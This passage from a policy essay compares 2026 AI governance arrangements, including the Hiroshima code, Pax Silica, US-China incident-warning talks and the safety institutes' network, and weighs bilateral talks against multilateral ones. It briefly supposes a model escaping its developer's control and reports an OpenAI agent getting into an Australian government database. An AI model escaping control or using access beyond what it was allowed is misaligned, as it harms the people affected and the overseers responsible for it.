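| Incident warning | A request to developers to share information, in the Hiroshima code | None for models | A channel between governments, not operational in mid-November |
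| Restraint | Plans for thresholds of severe risk, which governments never set | Limits on what rivals can obtain, but none on members' own models | "Joint guardrails" without details, and an unwritten military understanding |
| Inclusion of other states | 28 countries at Bletchley, 27 in the ministers' statement in Seoul | 26 participants, of which ten signed in San Francisco | None |

The strongest case for the talks with China over past commitments is that they could help the two governments warn each other about AI incidents. The Hiroshima code did not give Washington and Beijing a way to reach each other in an emergency, and China was not part of the G7 process. If the talks open an emergency channel and both sides use it honestly, it could matter more than any of the summit declarations.

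Neither Pax Silica nor the talks with China have replaced multilateral work on evidence and testing. The network of safety institutes still does most of that work, and the United States still belongs to it. The administration's new arrangements therefore look better than they would if it had also left the network.

Neither the earlier declarations nor the new arrangements limit what models members' own companies may build. Pax Silica restricts China's access to technology, which could slow China down but would not stop an American model from escaping its developer's control. In its accord, the White House asks American companies to prevent such an escape, but foreign governments have no part in that accord.

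### Two powers or 190

Supporters of direct talks can argue that the countries that matter most should settle the most urgent questions first. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Most of the leading developers are in those two countries, and a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers could be far worse than one between most other states. Two governments can also share sensitive facts about cyberattacks or weapons that they would not disclose to 190 delegations.

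American-led pacts and talks with China can also move faster than multilateral efforts. Bessent's proposal became a public agreement in five days, whereas the UN's Global Dialogue took almost three years to get from an advisory group to its first full session. And the texts that many countries signed grew vaguer as the summits grew larger.

Speed is a weaker argument for bilateral talks than it looks. The agreement took five days, but the channel was still not working nearly two months later. The ten members of the safety institutes' network went from a statement of intent in Seoul to the results of a joint test in six months, so a medium-sized group can evidently do technical work about as fast as two rivals can set up a channel. The administration knows there are options between two countries and 190, since it works through a group of about two dozen in Pax Silica.

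Critics of the talks can reply that outsiders cannot see what the two countries agreed. No one has published rules for the channel, and the military understanding is recorded only in an interview. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the incidents that worry each side could help an attacker. But neither the public nor the other government can easily show that a country has broken an unwritten promise. China, for example, could truthfully say that it never signed a statement on military AI.

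Such deals are also easy to reverse. In September, Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Two months later he announced joint guardrails. He could change his mind again, or a dispute over chips or Taiwan could interrupt the talks. The summit declarations were no harder to abandon, but other governments could cite them against Washington, and institutes with their own staff kept working after politicians lost interest. The talks with China have no such institution yet. A permanent office to run the channel would make them much harder to drop.

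The most difficult objection to answer concerns other countries. An accident with an American or Chinese model can harm people anywhere, and they would get no warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing. An OpenAI agent got into a government database in Australia, an American ally and a member of Pax Silica. Neither Pax Silica nor the US-China channel gives Australia a right to be told about the next incident or a say in the joint guardrails.

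Partners seem to have noticed the gap. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agreed to a separate dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, The Standard reported.
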